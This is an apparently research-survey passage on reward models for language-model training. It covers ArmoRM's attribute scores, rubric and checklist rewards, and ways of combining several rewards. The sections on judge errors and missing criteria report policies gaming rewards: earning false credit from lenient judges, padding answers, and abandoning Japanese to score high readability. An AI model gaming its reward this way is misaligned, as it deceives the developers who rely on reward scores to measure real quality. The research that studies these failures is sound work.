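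Most of the scores also rose with verbosity. Since all the weights are positive, any combination of these scores would inherit the bias. ArmoRM therefore subtracts some of the verbosity score from each attribute score $r_i$:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}, \qquad \text{where } \lambda_i \text{ makes } \operatorname{corr}(r_i', r_{\text{verbose}}) = 0.$$

With ordinary correlation, the right value is $\lambda_i = \operatorname{cov}(r_i, r_{\text{verbose}})/\operatorname{var}(r_{\text{verbose}})$. ArmoRM uses rank correlation, which has no such simple formula, and calculates the correlation on UltraFeedback. In a made-up example with $\lambda_i = 0.25$, a long answer with a verbosity score of 0.80 has its helpfulness score reduced from 0.70 to 0.50. A short answer with a verbosity score of 0.20 has its helpfulness score reduced only from 0.60 to 0.55, so it now ranks higher.

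The correction removes the correlation across UltraFeedback as a whole, but not necessarily for every kind of prompt. It may also penalize answers that need to be long. And the correlation can return during reinforcement learning, once the policy writes answers unlike those in UltraFeedback.

A small network called a gate then reads the prompt and gives each attribute a weight $g_i(x)$. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the final reward is

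$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r_i'(x,y).$$

Suppose instructions for picking a lock score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, and a refusal scores 0.3 and 0.9. If helpfulness has a weight of 0.2 and safety a weight of 0.8, the refusal has the higher weighted sum, 0.78 to 0.26. Changing the weights to 0.9 and 0.1 puts the instructions ahead, 0.82 to 0.36.

The researchers trained the gate on about a million comparisons, with everything else frozen. Its loss is

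$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l))\big),$$

where $\beta$ is a learned scaling factor that starts at 100. ArmoRM needs this factor because its scores lie close together. Without it, a gap of 0.02 would predict an almost even split between the two answers, but multiplying by 100 turns that into 88% for the winner.

ArmoRM learns from the grades how honest or safe an answer seems, but it still learns from comparisons of whole answers how much each attribute should count.

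ArmoRM's results on RewardBench in 2024 were impressive. The Bradley–Terry column is the model from which it started:

| Category | Bradley–Terry, 8 billion | ArmoRM, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| Difficult chat | 65.1 | 76.8 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 97.3 |
| Older test sets (half weight) | 74.9 | 74.3 |
| **Overall** | **83.6** | **89.0** |

It came within 0.3 points of a NVIDIA reward model with 340 billion parameters. (Later work usually leaves out the older test sets, which puts ArmoRM at about 90.)

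The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of named attributes, because ArmoRM also had extra data. For example, the gate's training data included 80,000 comparisons of steps in mathematical solutions, which could explain part of the 10.9-point gain in reasoning. A fairer test would put a single output on the same frozen network and train it on the same comparisons. If that also scored 89, the grades would have added nothing to accuracy.

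### Matched comparisons

*HelpSteer2-Preference* comes closest to such a test. NVIDIA's raters both graded and compared the same pairs of answers, and recorded whether the winner was slightly better, better or much better. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters in several ways:

| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
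| Bradley–Terry, winner only | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then weighted Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |

The weighted version multiplies the usual loss by 1, 2 or 3, so a "much better" pair counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one. Another version required a wider score gap for stronger preferences and did no better than plain Bradley–Terry.

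Adding four more attributes to helpfulness lowered the score by 0.6 points, a difference small enough to be chance. This fits the correlations, since correctness scores closely track helpfulness scores and the other three attributes predict helpfulness poorly. Grades and comparisons performed about equally well once the comparisons recorded how strongly one answer was preferred. Combining them worked best, probably because each captures differences that the other misses. Extrapolating the combined model's parameters in the direction that training had moved them raised its score to 94.1, the best on RewardBench in October 2024.

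Grades may help smaller models more. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that regression beat Bradley–Terry by a large margin across many base models, though the gap was much smaller for the stronger ones. That comparison is about the form of the labels, so it doesn't show that scoring several attributes is better than scoring one.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, argue for learning both kinds of score in one network. Their model, SMORM, has one output for overall preference and several for attributes, and is trained on the sum of the Bradley–Terry and regression losses. The network is meant to learn which answers are better from comparisons, and how to represent the differences between them from grades.

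Joint training raised the preference output's RewardBench score from 64.2 to 71.0 with Gemma, a 2-billion-parameter Google model. It raised the average of the attribute outputs from 66.0 to 79.9 with the 7-billion-parameter Mistral. In both cases, the joint model was trained on 40,000 comparisons and the 20,000 graded answers of HelpSteer2, while each baseline was trained on only one of these datasets, so the extra data could explain much of the gain.

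Their experiment on over-optimisation has better controls. The researchers kept only HelpSteer2 answers that also appeared among the comparisons, so the grades were the only new information. They then optimised a policy against each reward model, using prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data, and measured the results with a larger "gold" reward model. Averaging the scores of separate preference and attribute models helped under PPO, but in best-of-$n$ sampling it did worse than the preference model alone because the attribute model was weak. Joint training did better than both approaches in both tests.

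SMORM's preference output worked about as well alone as when averaged with the attribute outputs. The grades therefore seem to have helped by improving the shared network, and a developer could ignore the attribute outputs after training. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, an answer with a high preference score must have a reasonable average attribute score. However, an answer with a good average can still score very low on one attribute. The gold model also gave each answer a single score, which would not necessarily reflect that weakness.

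*Pragma-VL* (2026) compares three reward designs by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that handles images. A design with separate outputs for helpfulness and harmlessness worked best, while the single-output design left the policy far below its starting point. Single-score rewards have trained many successful policies, so a drop this severe suggests that this single-output model failed to learn a usable reward.

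### Standings on later tests

By 2025, high scores on RewardBench had become a weak sign of quality. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tested dozens of reward models on seven benchmarks and found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 often brought no improvement elsewhere. Their results include ArmoRM and FsfairX, a Bradley–Terry model whose RewardBench score matches that of the model ArmoRM started from:

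| Benchmark | FsfairX | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 84.7 | 90.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.9 | 66.5 |
| PPE, human preference | 63.1 | 60.6 |
| PPE, correctness | 61.1 | 60.6 |
| RMB | 70.2 | 64.6 |
| RM-Bench | 70.5 | 69.2 |
| JudgeBench | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| **Average** | **67.5** | **67.4** |

ArmoRM gained on both versions of RewardBench and lost on the other five tests. Its largest loss was on RMB, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness across 49 kinds of task. The 2024 result is therefore better evidence about performance on RewardBench than about reward models in general.

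*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the test. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Five of its categories cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. The sixth, ties, has prompts with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly favouring one right answer over another. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

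The top model on RewardBench 2, with 84.1, was the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, which gives a single score and uses the plain Bradley–Terry loss. Its average across all seven benchmarks was 85.8, about 18 points above ArmoRM's. Liu and colleagues attribute these results to the data. They started from a pool of 40 million public comparisons, used people and language models to check and correct the labels, and kept 26 million. For each pair checked in the first stage, a language model named the attributes a good answer should have, and annotators used this list when choosing a winner. The reward model was trained only on which answer won, without the lists.

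The single-score model still scored well in 2026. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists its average across RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench as 85.6, compared with 77.2 for a 32-billion-parameter model that reasons before judging. ArmoRM had dropped to 24th on the original RewardBench by September 2025, according to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026).

Attribute models may still have had an advantage in ignoring style, but better comparison data did more to overcome style bias than the design of either ArmoRM or NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter attribute model. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) gives these two models scores of 55.8 and 56.1 on RM-Bench's hard setting, in which the wrong answer is better presented. Two single-score Skywork models from 2024 scored 49.3 and 42.1, but another single-score model of that period, InternLM2 with 20 billion parameters, scored 62.8. The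 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 86.5.

A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee a better policy either. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and results in best-of-16 sampling. The scores predicted PPO results poorly. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 trained similarly good policies when the reward model and policy came from the same family and used similar training prompts. Some higher-scoring reward models from another family did much worse. A lead of a few points for either design is therefore weak evidence that it would train a better policy.

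### Whether named attributes make a reward interpretable

If single scores are at least as accurate, the main remaining argument for named attributes is that people can inspect and adjust them. Wang and colleagues give the example of an answer whose high score comes 40% from helpfulness and 60% from length. A developer who could see this would know the reward was biased and could remove the weight on length. Separate scores are also useful to researchers who need several rewards at once. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, trains a policy using ArmoRM's five UltraFeedback scores.

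The weights are easy to read but can be misleading when attributes overlap. Suppose one reward gives 90% of its weight to correctness and 10% to helpfulness, and another does the reverse. If both grades are on the same scale and correctness and helpfulness are as correlated as they are in HelpSteer2, the two rewards would have a correlation of 0.96. They would rank most answers the same way, so a large weight on correctness is weak evidence that correctness determined the ranking.

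An attribute's name also describes what the raters were asked to grade, which may differ from what the model learned. ArmoRM's honesty score predicts the honesty grade GPT-4 would give, and doesn't measure whether a claim is true or whether its author believed it. If GPT-4 gave higher honesty grades to confident answers, ArmoRM would learn to do the same.

Nadaf compared the internals of ArmoRM with those of an older Skywork model that outputs a single score. For each model, he identified the ten components that contributed most to the reward in each of four categories of answer pairs, which tested helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. Between any two categories, the Skywork model shared nine or ten of its top ten components, while ArmoRM shared six to eight. The Skywork model's preference also emerged at about the same late stage of processing in every category, while the stage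 varied much more in ArmoRM. These results are consistent with ArmoRM scoring different kinds of answer in different ways.

But it isn't evidence that the named scores are accurate. The same work found that a component's contribution is a poor guide to its effect on the reward. The analysis also replaced ArmoRM's prompt-dependent weights with a plain average of all 19 outputs, so the four categories are kinds of test question, not ArmoRM's own attributes.

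Nadaf's tests for bias were too small to be conclusive. ArmoRM favoured more confident and more heavily formatted answers, and the Skywork model penalised them, but each test used only two pairs. ArmoRM showed almost no preference for length, as expected from its verbosity correction, but that test used only three pairs. Nadaf's software can also examine each of ArmoRM's 19 outputs separately, so a researcher could test them more directly by adding a false claim to an answer and checking whether the truthfulness score falls while the scores for unrelated attributes stay about the same.

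## Checking answers against criteria written for each prompt

ArmoRM changes the weights on its 19 attributes from prompt to prompt, but the attributes stay the same. An answer about a drug dose and a wedding toast both get a score for correctness, although "correct" means different things in the two cases. A rubric replaces the fixed list with criteria written for one prompt, such as "recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours". A judge model checks whether an answer meets each criterion, and the results determine the reward.

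Rubrics, or sets of criteria written for each prompt, make reinforcement learning possible for open-ended tasks that have no single right answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, point out that training on checkable answers (RLVR) is equivalent to using a rubric with one criterion. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that rubrics can also supplement a check of the final answer with information about the quality of the reasoning.

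### Who writes the criteria

Physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion carries positive or negative points and is marked as met or not met. Few developers can afford this much expert time, so language models generate most training rubrics.

Gunjal and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o or o3-mini a question and a reference answer, and asked it for 7 to 20 criteria. Each criterion had to make sense on its own, so that a judge without medical knowledge could apply it. The model also labelled each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning a common mistake. The expertise comes from the reference answer, so its errors can end up in the rubric.

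Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, worked without reference answers. They used four small Qwen2.5 models to produce answers of varying quality to each prompt. A 72-billion-parameter model then wrote yes-or-no questions covering the ways an answer could fail, each with an importance weight from 0 to 100. On FollowBench, an instruction-following test, a policy trained on these checklists met every constraint in a prompt 75.3% of the time, compared with 72.8% for a policy trained on checklists based on the prompt alone.

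### From verdicts to a reward

If $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $v_j$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the usual reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

One question in the *Rubrics as Rewards* data is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a total deficit of 780 mEq but recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because rapid correction is risky. The table applies five of the rubric's seven criteria to two made-up answers. Answer A calculates the deficit and recommends the full 780 mEq. Answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but shows no calculation and ignores the patient's blood values.

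| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula for the bicarbonate deficit | 5 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | Not met | Met |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 4 | Not met | Met |
| Shows that 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780, then notes the adjusted dose | 3 | Not met | Not met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | 3 | Met | Not met |
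| **Score** | **20** | **8/20 = 0.40** | **9/20 = 0.45** |

Answer A recommends five times the reference dose but scores only 0.05 less than the other answer. In their experiments with weighted sums, Gunjal and colleagues gave every essential criterion a weight of 1.0 and every important one 0.7. With those weights, both answers would get 1.7 out of 4.1. A lenient judge could put A ahead, because A meets half of the fourth criterion and full credit for it would raise A's original score to 0.55. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) notes that in any such sum, an answer can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones.

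The scores then go into reinforcement learning like any other reward. Gunjal and colleagues used GRPO with groups of 16 answers to each prompt. Because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, a group containing only answers A and B would train the policy just as strongly if their scores differed by 0.05 as if they differed by 0.5.

### Rubrics compared with an overall grade

To test whether rubrics help, Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the baseline, the judge graded each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. In the best rubric method, the judge read the criteria first, then gave a single grade on the same scale. This method achieved relative gains over the baseline of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. A fixed list of four generic criteria did worse than prompt-specific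 rubrics.

A smaller experiment, with 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 for testing, helps explain where the gain comes from:

| What the judge used | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing besides the prompt and answer | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

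A rubric alone helped about as much as a reference answer alone, and a rubric based on a reference answer helped more than either. The choice of criteria mattered more than their weights. In a related test, using only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%, while removing the importance labels raised it from 37.2% to 38.8%.

The HealthBench results probably make rubrics look more effective than they are. HealthBench scores answers with rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and evaluation, so a policy that learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would also score higher in evaluation. The gain on GPQA-Diamond doesn't have this problem, but it is smaller. The best-performing method also gives each answer a single grade, which doesn't show which criteria the answer failed, so it loses one of the main advantages of a rubric.

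### Checklists compared with reward models

Viswanathan and colleagues wrote checklists for 130,000 prompts from WildChat. A 72-billion-parameter model scored each answer on each item from 0 to 100, and they averaged 25 scores per item to reduce noise. When a program could check an item, such as whether the answer contains a given word, they averaged the model's score with the program's result.

The researchers sampled two answers per prompt and kept the 40% of pairs whose scores differed most on at least one checklist item. The answer with the higher weighted average score was the preferred answer for DPO. In early trials, the policy sometimes learned to write an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, so the researchers added a requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly and in a suitable tone.

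They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model on this feedback, and on preferences from two reward models and from the same judge without a checklist. InFoBench and FollowBench test detailed instructions, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval test general requests:

| Source of preferences | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval (length-controlled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
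| Skywork reward model, 27 billion | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Judge's overall grade | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

Only the checklist improved all four scores. But the Skywork model did better on both tests of general requests, so the claim in the paper's title holds mainly for detailed instructions. Both reward models date from 2024, and Skywork has since released a much stronger one.

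The comparison with the judge's overall grade is the most informative because both methods used the same judge and the same number of samples. The checklist added 8.0 points on InFoBench and 5.0 on FollowBench. In one example, the judge without a checklist gave 100 to both a correct Spanish translation and a jumble of several languages. With the checklist, it gave them 95.2 and 0.

Checklists were less accurate than ArmoRM on RewardBench's safety items, picking the better answer on 71.4% of them compared with 90.5%. Viswanathan and colleagues did not intend checklists to replace safety training.

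### Fixed, prompt-specific and evolving criteria

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, arrange these methods by how closely the criteria depend on the prompt and the policy:

| Kind | Source of the criteria | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed principles | One list for all prompts | Constitutional AI |
| Prompt-specific | A new list for each prompt | *Rubrics as Rewards*, checklists |
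| Process-level | Criteria for steps in the model's reasoning | RLCER |
| Self-evolving | Revisions as the policy's answers change | EvoLM |

A constitution has been described as a prior distribution over possible criteria, and a rubric as a draw from that distribution once the prompt is known. These terms are mostly a shared vocabulary, since few of the systems they describe calculate probabilities over rubrics.

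Criteria can become much more specific as they evolve. In EvoLM, "Ensure mathematical accuracy" was replaced by a statement that the answer is 144, which is easier for a weak judge to apply. But the rubric and the policy may drift together, so that scores rise without the answers improving. Shan and Shao propose rescoring a fixed set of answers during training and checking whether the scores still correlate with the original ones, but nobody has tested this.

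The survey reports that the developers of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 use rubric-like criteria in training or data preparation, though they often give few details.

### When the judge is wrong

A policy can earn reward by meeting the criteria or by finding answers that the judge wrongly accepts. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often the second happens. They compared several judges with the majority verdict of three stronger models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On medical prompts, the results were:

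| Judge | Agreement with the panel | Criteria wrongly marked as met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% |

They then trained Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, using either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria for which the policy had just begun to receive credit and calculated the share that the whole panel rejected. With GPT-4o-mini on medical prompts, this share rose from 39% to 65%, so most of the new credits late in training were false. The policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share of false credits stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score kept rising.

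The mistakes were of three kinds. In 36% of them, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, as the lenient judge did with the bicarbonate calculation. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer only implied, and in 29%, for something related to the criterion that didn't meet it. The proportions were similar for both judges, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes. Splitting criteria so that each has only one requirement should prevent some mistakes of the first kind.

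### When the rubric leaves something out

A better judge can't make up for a criterion missing from the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B and had the panel of three models compare its answers with those from before training. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

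The rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 9% went to being correct or avoiding something undesirable. Adding more material could therefore reduce the policy's reward only slightly. Rubrics may be easier to write this way because listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could be misleading or bloated. This evidence is correlational, since the researchers did not rebalance the rubrics and retrain.

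Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for missing criteria before training starts. One of their examples is a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, and so gives full marks to an answer that also places Paris in Asia. Their method, RubricArmor, repeats a cycle of attack and repair:

1. An attacker model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious flaw.
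2. The judge model confirms that the answer gets full marks.
3. Another model, which doesn't see the rubric, confirms that the flaw is real and serious.
4. A repair model rewrites the rubric to catch the flaw.
5. The new rubric replaces the old one if the flawed answer now loses marks and a reviewer model approves the change.

The cycle runs for at most seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without a change. Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be better. Rubrics written directly from the prompt gave the better answer the higher score 70.1% of the time, and RubricArmor raised this to 77.1%. The best competing method reached 74.0%. When the attacker only described possible flaws, without writing an answer, the figure was 71.7%. The average number of criteria barely changed, so the gain came from improving the criteria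 rather than adding more.

Training with the repaired rubrics also produced better policies, with the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons across three models. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the style-controlled win rate on Arena-Hard was 53.5% before training, 54.1% with direct rubrics and 56.6% with RubricArmor. However, the same language model serves as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer, so a flaw it can't detect is likely to remain after every round.

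### The cost of judging and how to reduce it

*Rubrics as Rewards* uses 16 answers per prompt and an average of 7.5 criteria, so judging each criterion separately takes an average of 120 verdicts per prompt. Viswanathan and colleagues spent about four days judging their answers on eight H100 GPUs, and about three hours training each policy. Averaging 5 scores per criterion instead of 25 cut the judging time by more than half but made the gains on FollowBench less consistent.

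A judge can also check the whole rubric in one call, as in *Rubric Dropout* (2026). The method randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for the policy to exploit a fixed list.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, reduce the cost by choosing which criteria to judge. Their method, Rubric Response Theory, borrows from the statistics of exams. It assumes that every answer has one underlying quality $z$, and that the chance of meeting criterion $j$ is

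$$P(v_j = 1 \mid z) = \Phi\big(a_j(z - b_j)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The difficulty $b_j$ is the quality at which an answer has an even chance of passing, and the discrimination $a_j$ is how sharply that chance rises with quality. A small network predicts both from the text of the prompt and criterion, and keeps learning from new verdicts during training. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains all the verdicts, after allowing for a prior that favours values near zero.

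Suppose a rubric has two criteria worth equal points, both with a discrimination of 1, and their difficulties are 0 and 2. The usual formula gives 0.5 to an answer that meets only the easier criterion and to an answer that meets only the harder one. With a standard normal prior, Rubric Response Theory gives the first answer about 0.43 and the second about 0.61.

The same model estimates how informative each remaining verdict would be. If every answer in a group is almost certain to pass a criterion, checking it wastes money. Between 52% and 81% of criteria got the same verdict for every answer in a group. After each judgement, the method updates its estimates of quality and picks the most informative criterion left.

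Yazdani and colleagues tested this on four sets of rubrics, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model met 71.0% of criteria before training, 73.4% after GRPO with the usual weighted sum and 75.1% with the new reward. Judging only half the criteria shortened each training step by 24–29% on the medical and science prompts, and the result stayed within 0.1 points of the weighted sum with all criteria judged. When they picked half the criteria at random, the weighted sum's result fell by 2.3 points.

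The reduction in judge calls looks more reliable than the gain in quality. The new reward scored 0.2 points below the weighted sum with one other model and 0.1 points above it with another, and each condition had only one training run.

Assuming a single quality is also restrictive. The reward doesn't use the points the rubric's author assigned, so a criterion about a dangerous dose counts for more only if it happens to be more informative. In the bicarbonate example, answer A is better at calculation and answer B is safer, and a single quality can't represent that difference. Yazdani and colleagues suggest that a version with several qualities could handle such trade-offs.

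### How much human judgement remains

Even when doctors write and apply the criteria, they often disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 doctors, usually two per case. The doctors disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Differences in strictness between doctors explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The rest depended on the particular case.

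Missing context or ambiguous wording in a prompt more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. More complete prompts might therefore reduce disagreement, although these labels explained only about 3% of the variation.

GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. A model can therefore replace a typical physician as the judge without much loss of accuracy on average. But it gives a single verdict even where two physicians might have disagreed, so the reward no longer shows that the case was disputed.

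Humans contribute less when a model also writes the rubric. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, their contribution is limited to the question, the reference answer and the researchers' instructions about what a rubric should contain, though stronger language models write some of the reference answers in such datasets. In the HealthBench experiment, removing the reference answer lowered the score by 3.9 points, while replacing the physicians' rubrics with a model's reference-based ones did not lower it.

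Checklists and RubricArmor use the user's request as their main human input. That may be enough when the user specifies the requirements, such as three paragraphs in formal Spanish. The request gives much less information about how cautious a medical answer should be, or whether a reader would prefer a shorter one. People's comparisons of whole answers contain some of that information, but a rubric includes it only if its author thinks to write it down.

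## Combining several rewards into one number

Rubric verdicts, attribute grades and the scores of separate reward models all have to become one number before reinforcement learning can use them. The usual aggregation rule is a weighted sum. With rewards $r_1, \dots, r_K$ and weights $w_1, \dots, w_K$, it is

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, r_k(x,y).$$

Fine-Grained RLHF fixes the weights in advance, and ArmoRM learns weights that change with the prompt. In both cases, a reward's influence on training depends on its weight, how much its scores vary, and how easily the policy can raise them.

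### Weight and influence

GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so a reward affects training only through the differences between those answers' scores. If helpfulness scores in a group range from −5 to 5 and safety scores from 0 to 1, then with equal weights, the gap between the least and most helpful answers counts ten times as much as the gap between the least and most safe.

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) measured this influence as the correlation between a reward and the advantage. For uncorrelated rewards with equal weights, this correlation is the reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. In the paper's simulation, two rewards had standard deviations of 1 and 5. The total then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{26}$, or about 5.1, so the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. A policy would therefore learn almost entirely from the second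 reward.

They saw the effect when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model to translate English into readable Japanese. One automatic score rewarded accuracy and another rewarded readability. GPT-4o-mini then judged how often each trained model's translation beat the original model's:

| Training | Accuracy score | Readability score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | – |
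| GRPO on the plain sum | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| GRPO with each reward normalised first | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The model trained on the plain sum learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. In one example, it replied with a simple English paraphrase, which scored 0.99 for readability. The damage varied by model. With Sarashina, a Japanese model, the plain sum still produced a win rate of 66.0%.

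Changing the weights can also have little effect when one reward is much easier to earn than another. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for using at most 4,000 tokens. In a similar run with a smaller model, the length reward was close to its maximum within about 100 steps, while accuracy fell at first. Under GRPO, cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, by no more than 0.4 percentage points. The share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25. Shortening an answer is much easier than solving a harder problem, so the model learns to do it even for a small reward.

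### Normalising each reward before adding

Ichihara and colleagues' remedy, in the last row of the translation table, is to normalise each reward within the group before adding. Answer $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, \frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)},$$

with all the weights equal to 1 in their version. NVIDIA's GDPO, from January 2026, does the same and then rescales the results across the whole training batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

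Liu and colleagues gave a further reason for this order. Suppose the policy writes two answers, and each can earn two rewards of 0 or 1, for a total between 0 and 2. These are the advantages before the batch rescaling, using the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of answers:

| Totals of the two answers | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
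| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |

GRPO divides by the spread of the total rewards, so an answer that earns both rewards gets no more credit than one that earns a single reward. GDPO gives the answer that earns both twice as much credit.

GDPO does not recover every distinction lost by adding rewards together. When three answers all total 1, but the first two earn one reward and the third earns the other, the two sets of advantages are exact opposites. With equal weights they cancel, so the policy learns nothing from that group under either method. This contradicts Liu and colleagues' suggestion that GDPO would learn from such a group.

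In their experiments, GDPO usually did better than GRPO:

| Task and model | Accuracy: untrained | GRPO | GDPO | Rule broken: GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% | 23.7% | 19.3% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME, Qwen3, 4 billion | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Code, DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion | 47.3% | 63.2% | 65.8% | 14.2% | 14.3% |

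The rule was a required format in the tool-use task and the length limit in the other tasks. The code figures are for one of four test sets, and accuracy there is the share of test cases passed. On AIME, both methods lowered accuracy compared with the untrained model, but GDPO lowered it less. When the researchers added a third reward for code that ran without errors, pass rates were about the same under both methods, but GDPO produced fewer bugs and usually fewer overlong answers.

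Programs can check all of these rewards, so the experiments don't show how GDPO handles learned scores for attributes such as helpfulness and harmlessness. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), from Apple, came somewhat closer to testing this. It applied GDPO to image captions, with graded rewards for precision, coverage and language quality, and reported better results than with ordinary GRPO.

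### When equal influence is a mistake

Normalisation also magnifies differences that don't matter. Suppose four answers earn a reward of 0 or 1 for correctness and have almost identical style scores:

| Answer | Correctness | Style | Plain sum | Advantage after separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.49 | 1.49 | −0.36 |
| B | 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 | +0.87 |
| C | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.87 |
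| D | 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 | +0.36 |

Training would make the wrong answer D more likely and the correct answer A less likely because of a 0.02 difference in style. The plain sum scores both correct answers well above the wrong ones.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, reports four variants of GDPO, none of which beat a baseline that gave secondary rewards only for correct answers. This was not a clean test, because one run was unstable and another ran out of memory. Still, the guide's diagnosis for the basic version with five rewards was that normalising them all had diluted the correctness signal.

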